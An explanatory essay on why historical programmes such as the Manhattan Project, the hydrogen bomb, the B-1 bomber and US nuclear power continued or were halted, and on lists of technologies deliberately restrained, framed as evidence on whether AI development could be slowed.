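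Tucker and Mahan write that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons capabilities by the late 1960s. Nixon gave up the American weapons before there was any treaty and without any way of checking what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet government signed a ban in 1972 and then secretly built a much larger programme, which Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged only in 1992. So a president could stop unilaterally while a rival carried on, and American security did not obviously suffer, probably because the country kept its nuclear weapons. But Nixon's decision did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying.

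## Why some programmes continued after their original reason had gone

Most of the programmes that presidents and Congress cancelled had a substitute or had already met their main goal. Other programmes continued after losing their original reason. The scientists who first called for an American atomic bomb wanted to have one before Germany did. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down.

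### The bomb without a German rival

American fear of a German bomb was greatest in the middle of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that June that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, Compton had no intelligence to support this and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. They did, but at about the same time Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare.

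British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic project was making no real progress, but Groves would not rely on this. He replied in January 1944 that Germany reportedly had enough raw material, that its scientists had taken an early interest, and that he could not disregard the danger until someone had explained away both points.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found correspondence with the physicist Werner Heisenberg. He concluded from it that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The U.S.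 Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later description of the papers as "irrefutable". Restricted Data describes him as less certain at the time, and Groves apparently was not convinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

Few people received this news officially. Stimson, the secretary of war, told selected members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling some of them that there had been a serious race "in the early part of this effort". Some scientists at Los Alamos had worked it out by the end of the year. But Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), at the Chicago laboratory, wrote in *The Franck Report* that they had worried about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe.

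Senior officials already had another use for the bomb, against Japan. Makhijani reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1995 that the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific, in May 1943, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. Groves overstated the case when he told Stimson in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". According to TIME's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, he later recalled Roosevelt telling him on 30 December 1944 that he was willing to use the bomb on Germany.

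Vannevar Bush had also written to Roosevelt in March 1942 that using the bomb successfully might decide the war. Officials therefore had a reason to build it besides the German threat, which was the only reason for many of the scientists, especially those who had fled Europe.

### Three objections

Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when the German threat faded. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a debate.

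Conversations before and after he left gave Rotblat a sense of why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, written down some 40 years later, but it is the closest thing to a survey of their motives.

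The Franck Report followed on 11 June 1945. It recommended demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan could start an arms race and wreck any chance of international control. Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that Stimson's advisers on atomic policy, the Interim Committee, had already concluded on 1 June that the Army should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's panel of four scientists, which included Oppenheimer and Fermi, answered on 16 June. Atomic Archive's *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) records that they wanted to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon first, but saw no acceptable alternative to using it.

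Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, organised the last appeal. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it on 17 July, the day after the first test. Groves insisted that it go through official channels and did not send it to Stimson's office until August. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), an assistant there filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

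None of this changed the schedule, partly because both documents were about using the bomb and neither proposed an end to production. Both also came when the plants were already running, and the people who wrote them had no authority over the project and no way to reach the public or Congress. According to the National Security Archive's *Plan of Operations* (1945), Groves expected on 24 July that the first bomb would be ready between 1 and 10 August. That was almost exactly what he had forecast in April. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than in the weeks after Germany surrendered.

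### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and members of Congress wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, also called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb alone. A small group at Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war, but nobody had a design that worked.

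The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether it should start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met at the end of October 1949. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present advised against the effort.

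The committee's arguments were partly practical. Making tritium, a form of hydrogen that the Super needed, would use reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories, thought it wrong to start a production programme before anyone knew there was something to produce. The committee also believed that the American stock of atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Its moral argument was that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be useful mainly for killing whole populations. Six members said the United States should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

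The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the leaders of the congressional committee on atomic energy disagreed with the majority. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they said yes, and he announced the same day that the work would go on.

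The advisers were right that the existing hydrogen bomb design was poor. Calculations during 1950 showed that it would probably not work. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and most of the technical opposition ended. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952.

### The B-1 bomber, 1977–81

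The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace the ageing B-52 and fly through Soviet air defences at low altitude. The manufacturer, Rockwell, first flew a prototype in 1974. On 30 June 1977 President Carter cancelled plans to build 244 of the aircraft. He argued that B-52s could launch long-range cruise missiles from outside the defences at much lower cost.

Congress had already appropriated money for production. In early 1978 the Senate voted 58 to 37 to insist on taking back $462 million of it, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 662*. The House at first refused but then agreed, so the president and both chambers had stopped production.

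But Carter had kept some research money as insurance, and the four prototypes went on flying until April 1981. By then Ronald Reagan had won the presidency on a promise to rebuild the armed forces. In October 1981 he ordered 100 of a modified version, the B-1B, to fill the gap until a stealth bomber, which radar could hardly detect, was ready. In July 1983 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed dropping the B-1B and giving more money to the stealth bomber, but the Senate set his amendment aside by 68 votes to 30 (Voteview, 1983). Rockwell delivered the last aircraft in 1988.

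### Fear of a rival

If fear of a rival keeps a programme going, the programme should speed up when the rival advances and slow down when the rival gives up. The hydrogen bomb fits this pattern well. American scientists had known about the idea for seven years without making a large effort to develop it, and Truman approved such an effort five months after the first Soviet atomic test. At the decisive meeting, he asked only whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. The fear was reasonable, since Soviet physicists were already working on one.

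The theory that rivals drive programmes fits the atomic bomb only at the start. American work accelerated in 1942 out of fear of a German programme, even though that programme was losing priority at the time. When the fear weakened in 1944, the work did not slow. Groves's reported remark about the Soviets suggests that some officials already saw another rival, and the Japanese were still fighting. These other enemies may well explain why the work continued. But if any new enemy can replace the old one, no evidence about a particular rival could count against the theory.

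Fear partly explains the B-1's revival. The Soviet Union had strong air defences in both 1977 and 1981, but it invaded Afghanistan in between, and American voters and politicians became more worried about Soviet power. This helps to explain why Reagan wanted a larger defence budget, but not why he spent part of it on an aircraft that his predecessor had judged unnecessary.

### Money already spent

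A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered, whether or not the project continues. The decision to continue should depend only on the remaining cost and the likely benefit. According to the sunk-cost explanation, people count past spending anyway, because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money. If this is right, then of two projects with equal remaining costs and benefits, the one with more money already spent on it is more likely to continue.

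The comparison is difficult because a project that has spent a lot often has little left to pay. Groves reported that the Manhattan Project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March 1945 and would have spent about $1,950 million by the end of June:

$$\$1{,}950\ \text{million} - \$1{,}493\ \text{million} = \$457\ \text{million}$$

The last three months before the test accounted for less than a quarter of the total cost. Anyone who believed the bomb would shorten the war with Japan had a good reason to spend that money, however much the project had already cost.

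Officials did worry about past spending, though, because they would be blamed if the project failed. Truman, then a senator, wanted to investigate the project in 1944 and warned Stimson that the War Department would be responsible for any waste. Patterson (1945), the under-secretary of war, recorded a similar threat from Representative Engel of the House Appropriations Committee, who said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, said nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, but if it failed "they won't investigate anything else". In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes later sat on the Interim Committee as Truman's representative and pressed for using the bomb quickly.

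These warnings are good evidence because the people who gave them did not yet know the outcome. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) is weaker evidence. It says that only a military weapon could have justified so much time and money, but Stimson was defending a decision already under attack. Still, none of these documents shows that anybody would have stopped the project if it had been cheaper. An official U.S. Army history maintains that no responsible official ever questioned using the bomb if it worked.

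Past spending cannot explain the hydrogen bomb, because the government had spent very little on it by 1949. It is also a weak explanation for the B-1, since Carter and Congress stopped production after the government had spent billions of dollars on development. That spending did make the revival cheaper and faster, because Reagan could buy a modified version of an aircraft that had already flown.

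### Contracts and votes

Another explanation is that firms and agencies spread contracts over as many states and congressional districts as possible, so that members of Congress will defend the programme to protect jobs. If this is right, members with contracts in their districts should vote for a programme more often than similar members without them, and widely spread programmes should survive more often.

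The explanation accounts for almost nothing about the atomic bomb, because most of Congress did not know what the project was for and the spending was concentrated at a few sites. It also can't explain the hydrogen bomb decision, which Truman made himself before there were any large contracts to spread.

The B-1 bomber is a good test of whether spreading contracts across many states protects a programme. Rockwell used more than 5,000 suppliers in nearly every state. During the 1970s its chief lobbyist met Air Force officers at the Pentagon to work out who should approach each member of Congress, drawing on union leaders as well as executives. This failed to save the aircraft in 1977 and 1978. The Senate was much more favourable in 1983, but contracts probably weren't the main reason, since the supplier network had already existed at the time of the earlier vote. The president, the party controlling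 the Senate and the public mood had all changed since then. However, production was under way by 1983, so more jobs were at stake.

Two votes on one aircraft are too few to separate these influences. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *Foreign Aid and Domestic Politics*, tried to separate them for foreign aid, which has few natural supporters among voters and might seem to need contracts to win votes. They modelled an aid agency that can place contracts where they win support in Congress, but makes its aid less effective by doing so. They then examined how USAID, the American aid agency, distributed its contracts across congressional districts and how House members voted in 1995–96. They found little evidence that USAID was placing contracts to build support, apparently because the contracts had little effect on members' votes on aid.

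That result counts against contract spreading as a general rule, but aid contracts are a weak test of it because a consultancy's contract matters much less to most districts than an aircraft factory. Studies of votes on weapons are a better comparison. *Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* reports that most research on defence and foreign policy votes finds ideology the strongest influence and constituents' economic interests not very important. The article disputes that conclusion, using key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. It argues that earlier studies counted only what constituents earned by supplying the military and ignored their stake in the wider aims of security policy. That argument supports the influence of economic interests in general but gives no particular support to contract spreading.

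Even a clear link between contracts and votes would be hard to interpret. A district with a large bomber factory tends to elect representatives who favour bombers and seek seats on the committees that oversee the Pentagon. Those representatives might vote the same way even if the factory closed. Contracts may also influence decisions that never reach a vote, such as whether to keep prototypes flying.

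### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power networks and other large technical systems, argued that society can easily shape a young system, but that the system increasingly shapes society as it ages and grows. An old, large system includes special-purpose machines, big structures, trained people and organisations whose future depends on it. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of such a system to continue, though he thought a war or an economic crisis could still divert it.

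One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. The government began it in 1918 to power factories that would make nitrates for explosives, but the First World War ended long before the dam was ready. Politicians argued for years over what to do with it. In 1933 Congress gave it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a new federal corporation for electricity, flood control and fertiliser.

If programmes have momentum, an organisation will look for new tasks when the old one ends, and larger and older programmes will be harder to stop. The Manhattan Project fits the first prediction. In April 1945, before the project had produced a bomb, Groves was listing future work that included naval engines, commercial power and medical uses. He estimated costs of $892 million for the year from July, although he expected savings if the war ended early.

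Wellerstein writes that the Manhattan Project's expensive plants declined after the war and that the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s. Existing buildings and staff were evidently not enough to keep it at full strength when scientists wanted to return to universities and politicians had not settled on a policy. The programme expanded with the Cold War, which fits fear of a rival better than momentum as an explanation.

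The hydrogen bomb is even harder to explain by momentum alone. The Atomic Energy Commission had the most experience of nuclear weapons, but its senior advisers and a majority of its commissioners opposed the crash programme. They wanted more and better atomic bombs instead, so the momentum of the existing work may have made a new line of work less attractive. Momentum describes much better what happened after Truman approved the programme. The new design excited the scientists, a second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, and the programme became a permanent part of American defence.

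The B-1 bomber is the best example. The Air Force had wanted a new bomber since Kennedy cut back the B-70, and officers who wanted one were still serving after Carter, who cancelled the B-1, left office. Flight tests preserved knowledge of the aircraft for four years, whereas the supersonic airliner's contractors began to disperse within two months of losing their funding. The programme still needed Reagan's election, and the B-1 would probably not have gone into production if Carter had won again. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Air Force switched the B-1B to conventional bombing.

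### Reading momentum backwards

The main objection to momentum as an explanation is that people usually identify it after a programme has survived. They point to the programme's staff, factories and political supporters. If a programme was cancelled, they say that it never had enough momentum or that a stronger force overcame it. Because the explanation fits both results, it can't be used to predict which programmes will continue.

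The government cancelled Apollo's last planned landings and the Super Collider, although both had much of what supposedly protects a programme. Judging from the B-1 alone would therefore overstate how hard it is to stop a programme that large contractors support.

To answer the objection, researchers would need a list of programmes drawn up without regard to how they ended, such as GAO's list of major Energy Department projects. They would have to establish when each project's original purpose weakened, record its staff, age, past spending, remaining cost and spread of contracts at that date, and only then check which projects survived. If the larger and older projects survived more often than others with similar remaining costs and benefits, a prediction based on momentum would have proved correct. Controlling for remaining cost is essential, because otherwise a sensible decision to finish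 a nearly complete project could be mistaken for momentum.

Researchers would need a different comparison to separate the effect of contracts on votes from the effect of beliefs. When a state redraws its congressional districts, some members gain or lose a weapons factory without changing their opinions or their party. If their votes on the weapon then changed more than those of other members, gaining or losing the factory would be the likely cause.

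## How regulation, protest and treaties slowed technologies in peacetime

Congress and presidents could stop the Super Collider or the B-1 by refusing to pay for them. They could not stop civilian nuclear power this way, because electricity companies ordered most of the reactors and raised the money. Regulators, courts, states and protesters could delay a reactor, raise its cost or deny it a site. Reactor orders fell from 42 in 1973 to none after 1978, and people still disagree about how much of the decline opponents caused.

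### Reactor orders and cancellations

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Actual capacity in 2000 was 98 gigawatts, less than an eighth of the low forecast.

The forecast seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. Utilities ordered 196 reactors between 1965 and 1973, and electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it every ten years. Manufacturers had also sold some early plants at fixed prices and paid for the overruns themselves, so buyers did not see the full cost.

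The table's figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a statistical yearbook from the Department of Energy. It counts 259 reactors ordered since 1953, 124 of which were later cancelled.

| Year | Ordered | Cancelled | Construction permits issued | Operable at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
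| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 78 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had postponed 70 of the reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974. Some expected to sell less electricity than they had planned for, and others could not raise the money because of inflation. Utilities had cancelled more than 50 reactors and almost stopped ordering new ones before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979.

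Nuclear output kept growing for decades after the orders stopped. Utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the number in operation peaked at 112 in 1990. Utilities then learned to run their reactors for more of the year, which raised output from 66% of the maximum in 1990 to 88% in 2000. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) counts 172 gigawatts of cancelled plans, including later proposals, more than the country's operating, retired and prospective capacity combined.

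### Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they make major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission applied it narrowly to reactors. Its licensing boards considered environmental matters, such as the warm water a plant discharged, only if somebody raised them, and left water quality to other agencies. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington called the commission's reading of the law "crabbed" and told it to carry out its own full environmental review of each plant.

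The commission issued eight construction permits and six full-power operating licences in 1972, so accounts that say the ruling stopped licensing for about 18 months can't be quite right. Nor did the ruling deter buyers, since orders nearly doubled the next year. Its effect was slower, because every reactor now needed a long environmental study, which opponents could challenge in hearings and in court. The utility finished the Calvert Cliffs plant anyway. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, cited the plant as a success that produced electricity for 1.7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

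After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing in 1975, imposed a ten-month moratorium on operating licences. It also began to require an approved evacuation plan before a plant could open, which gave local governments new influence over licensing. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the county declared that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in a plan. The finished plant received a full-power licence in April 1989, but the utility shut it down two months later and never restarted it.

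Construction times lengthened throughout this period. Utilities ordered 56 reactors from 1965 to 1967, and the country had 42 more in operation at the end of 1974 than at the end of 1965, so an early reactor probably took seven or eight years from order to operation. No reactor ordered after 1974 was completed, so the eight licensed for full power in 1987 had taken at least 12 years, and the one licensed in 1996 at least 21. Regulators caused only part of this delay, because utilities also slowed construction when they were short of money or no longer expected to need the electricity so soon.

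### How much of the decline regulation caused

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) has the fullest evidence on why utilities cancelled reactors. It covers the 100 cancelled by the end of 1982. The researchers took the reasons from state regulators' written decisions or asked the companies. Most cancellations had at least two causes. Lower forecasts of electricity demand contributed to about half, and trouble raising money contributed to 44. Regulation contributed to 37 but was never the only reason. Utilities cancelled 18 partly or wholly because another source of power had become cheaper, and state authorities blocked six by refusing certificates.

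Utilities supplied many of these answers, and none of the five reasons is bad management by the utility. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, wrote that some companies had underestimated how hard a reactor was to build, and that the industry had committed itself to large reactors before it had finished any. Duke Power completed a reactor at its McGuire plant in North Carolina for $900 per kilowatt of capacity, less than a third of the cost at Shoreham. Both plants had to meet the same federal safety rules, though Shoreham faced far more local opposition.

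The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power corporation, could borrow easily and had no shareholders, but its forecasts of demand fell so far that it could not justify finishing at least four reactors. This suggests that weak demand could end a project even when money was available. Across the country, total electricity generation grew by only about 2% a year from 1973 to 1982. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a federal review of power plants of all kinds, also puts slower growth in demand first among its five causes of cancellations and delays.

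But weak demand affected coal as well, and utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units in the years when they cancelled 100 reactors. To explain the difference, the Energy Information Administration points to nuclear plants' longer construction times, higher cost and greater uncertainty about the final cost. Regulation made all three worse. GAO attributed rising costs partly to an outdated licensing process and to unexpected actions by state agencies and public interest groups.

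Interest rates and regulatory delay are difficult to separate, because each makes the other more expensive. Suppose a utility spends the cost of a plant evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a constant rate *r* until it opens. The final bill is then the construction cost multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

With six years of construction and 5% interest, interest adds 17% to the cost. Doubling the construction time raises that to 37%. If construction still takes six years but the interest rate is 12%, close to what utilities paid around 1980, interest adds 46%. With both changes, it adds 124%. The combined increase is more than twice the sum of the two separate increases, so there is no single correct figure for the share that regulators caused.

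In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, puts much more of the blame on regulation. It says safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. That seems too high for regulation alone, given the threefold difference between McGuire and Shoreham and the effect of interest rates.

Weak demand probably explains the timing of the collapse better, because orders fell by 90% within two years of the oil embargo, while the rules had been tightening for longer. Regulation and poor management better explain why utilities cancelled reactors so much more often than coal plants, and why orders never recovered. France decided on a large nuclear programme in 1974, after the same rise in oil prices, and its state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. So a country could still build reactors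 quickly where the government wanted them and one company did the work.

The 100 cancelled reactors had cost about $10 billion, nearly 7% of what utilities spent on building power plants from 1972 to 1982. Customers and taxpayers paid most of it, because state regulators usually let utilities recover their losses through electricity bills, and utilities deducted the losses from their taxable income.

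### City motorways

Opponents of the Interstate highways blocked many local routes but did not stop the system. In January 1959 San Francisco's governing board withdrew its support for seven of the city's ten planned freeways. Residents elsewhere objected to routes that would demolish homes, often in poor and black neighbourhoods where land was cheap. In Boston, Governor Francis Sargent stopped most new freeway construction inside the ring road in 1970 and later cancelled two major routes through the city.

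Courts and Congress strengthened the opponents' position. In March 1971 the Supreme Court, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, set aside the approval of a motorway through a park in Memphis. A 1966 law barred federal officials from funding roads through parks if there was a feasible and prudent alternative, and the Court said they must take this restriction seriously. The state never built that stretch, and the Interstate now goes around the city. In 1973 Congress let cities give up planned Interstate segments and spend an equivalent sum on public transport. Boston used the money for railway lines along one of the cancelled routes.

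The money swap mattered because a governor who cancelled a road had previously lost both the federal grant, which covered 90% of the cost, and the construction jobs. But the cancelled segments totalled a few hundred miles, while the finished network was over 42,000 miles long and the largest public works programme of its time. Drivers could go around a missing section. A campaign against a road, or against a data centre today, can succeed by moving the project elsewhere.

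### The test ban and peaceful explosions

The treaty of August 1963 between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It also banned underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Its purpose was to end fallout from weapons tests, but it applied to any nuclear explosion, so it also covered several civilian projects.

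One was Orion, a spacecraft that would have dropped small atomic bombs behind it and been pushed forward by the blasts, with a heavy plate and shock absorbers to protect the crew. Engineers at the company General Atomic began work in 1958 and flew a small model with ordinary explosives. The treaty made it illegal to test Orion with atomic bombs in the air or in space, and the project closed in 1965. It was already in difficulty, because the Air Force had no clear military use for it and NASA had committed itself to chemical rockets for Apollo. In 1965 Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on Orion, blamed the treaty's supporters, but also the Pentagon, NASA and other scientists.

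The Atomic Energy Commission's Plowshare programme was meant to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions. In July 1962 it exploded a bomb in Nevada that dug a crater about 1,280 feet wide and 320 feet deep, and much of the debris drifted away in the wind. Nuclear excavation near a border, such as for a new canal through Central America, would very likely have violated the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. A commission that studied the canal reported in 1970 that nobody had shown nuclear excavation to be feasible.

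The treaty still allowed Plowshare to explode bombs deep underground, and it did so until 1973 to release natural gas from rock. The explosions released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and companies would not sell it to households. The programme ended a few years later. The treaty probably ended excavation sooner, but excavation might well have failed anyway, since the gas work failed even though it was permitted.

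The treaty did much less to stop the weapons tests it was aimed at. The United States moved them underground and carried out roughly twice as many after 1963 as before. The Soviet Union, which had also signed, used more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes up to 1988. One made a reservoir in Kazakhstan in 1965 and spread fallout beyond the Soviet border.

### The recombinant DNA pause

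In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks.

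The request to pause some recombinant DNA experiments was voluntary. It mainly covered experiments with tumour viruses and with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and it advised caution about animal DNA. Scientists seem to have complied almost completely. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* overstates the request by calling it a temporary ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

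In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most of it, with stricter safety measures for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into detailed rules in June 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as experiments went on without the feared accidents. The company Genentech used recombinant DNA to make human insulin in 1978, and regulators approved the drug in 1982.

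The recombinant DNA pause worked under unusually easy conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the people asking for restraint were leaders in the field, and one government agency paid for much of the work. The pause was also short, and no company had a product waiting. AI Impacts says that regulation afterwards remained stricter than it had been before 1974.

### Lists of technologies that people chose not to build

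Several researchers have collected such cases to find out whether people could also hold back AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives the longest list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He gathered publicly documented examples from many countries and centuries and grouped them by the apparent reason for restraint. They include the nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas also counts 31 to 38 countries that pursued or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and says most of these programmes ended without a bomb.

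Many of these delays had nothing to do with danger. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Weavers worked for some 5,000 years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Other cases are historically doubtful. Maas includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but many historians describe it as strict control because the country never gave up guns entirely. His list shows that technologies can be delayed a long time for many reasons, but it is much weaker evidence that people can delay them on purpose.

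AI Impacts used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, and then put the same questions to each case. They have published three detailed case studies:

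- Geoengineering, in this case putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have prevented most research.
- Nuclear power, which some countries banned and others made very expensive.
- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks they might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month.

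AI Impacts concludes that social disapproval is powerful when enforceable rules support it, and that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. It also finds that preventing people from using a technology slows its development, because builders get less practice. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful.

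Another study looked only at protest movements. It examined six technologies that had strong commercial or strategic backing, as AI does, and had drawn protests: geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (the gases that damage the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops. For each, it estimated how much the protests had raised the chance of the outcome the protesters wanted. The estimates range from 1–10 percentage points, for stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990, to 40–70 points, for some of Britain's climate targets in 2019.

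Those numbers are guesses based on a few hours of reading per case by somebody who had taken part in protests against AI, and in most of the cases the protesters got at least some of what they wanted. The account of genetically modified crops is still interesting, because European governments stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s even though the industry had plenty of money for lobbying and no disaster had occurred. The outbreak of mad cow disease, which had no connection with genetic modification, had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food.

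### Two objections

Critics say the lists are full of technologies few people badly wanted. A ten-gigaton bomb has no sensible target, and missiles had made the nuclear aircraft unnecessary. If governments gave up only what was useless to them, their restraint is not evidence of what they would do with something valuable.

Maas replies that this judgement depends too much on hindsight. Once a government has dropped a technology, people assume it never could have worked, even if officials at the time thought it could. He also thinks the lists are too short, because proposals that nobody built leave few records. He is probably right about the missing cases, but they would include many bad ideas, so a longer list would not necessarily contain a higher share of valuable technologies.

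Nuclear power and modified crops are better counterexamples to the objection, because both had proved their commercial value. But AI Impacts considers the main weakness of its case studies to be that companies may have had much less to gain than society did. Everyone benefits from the cleaner air that nuclear power brings, but a utility earns money only from selling electricity. Vaccine makers could already sell every dose they made. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when one institution controlled a technology and nobody could profit from it before it was finished, and he sees little of either condition in AI.

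The second objection is that delaying a technology does not prevent it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has argued that useful general-purpose technologies always spread eventually. The Ottoman Empire, for instance, resisted printing in Turkish until the 1720s but then adopted it. American nuclear power also partly fits this view, since Georgia Power and its partners opened two new reactors in 2023 and 2024, the first in the country that a utility had ordered since the 1970s.

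Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the delay. The biologists of 1974 wanted time to write safety rules, and a few months were enough to start. Opponents of nuclear power wanted to prevent accidents and waste, so 40 years with hardly any new orders was a large success by their standards. Neither delay would satisfy somebody who thinks a technology must never exist. Sixty years without spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions comes closest, but the test ban was helped by the fact that no country much wanted one.

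### Progress after a pause

A delay would also be worth less if it were followed by catch-up growth, which is faster progress after a pause that recovers some or all of the lost time. This could happen if a ban stops one technology while the things it depends on keep improving. Some people expect it with AI because computer chips would keep getting better.

AI Impacts looked for technologies that had progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then grew in a burst back to the old trend. It searched two collections of data, one with 21 histories of technical progress, such as the speed of vehicles, and the other with 135 series, mostly on costs and quantities produced. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. Out of several hundred graphs, it found one partial example.

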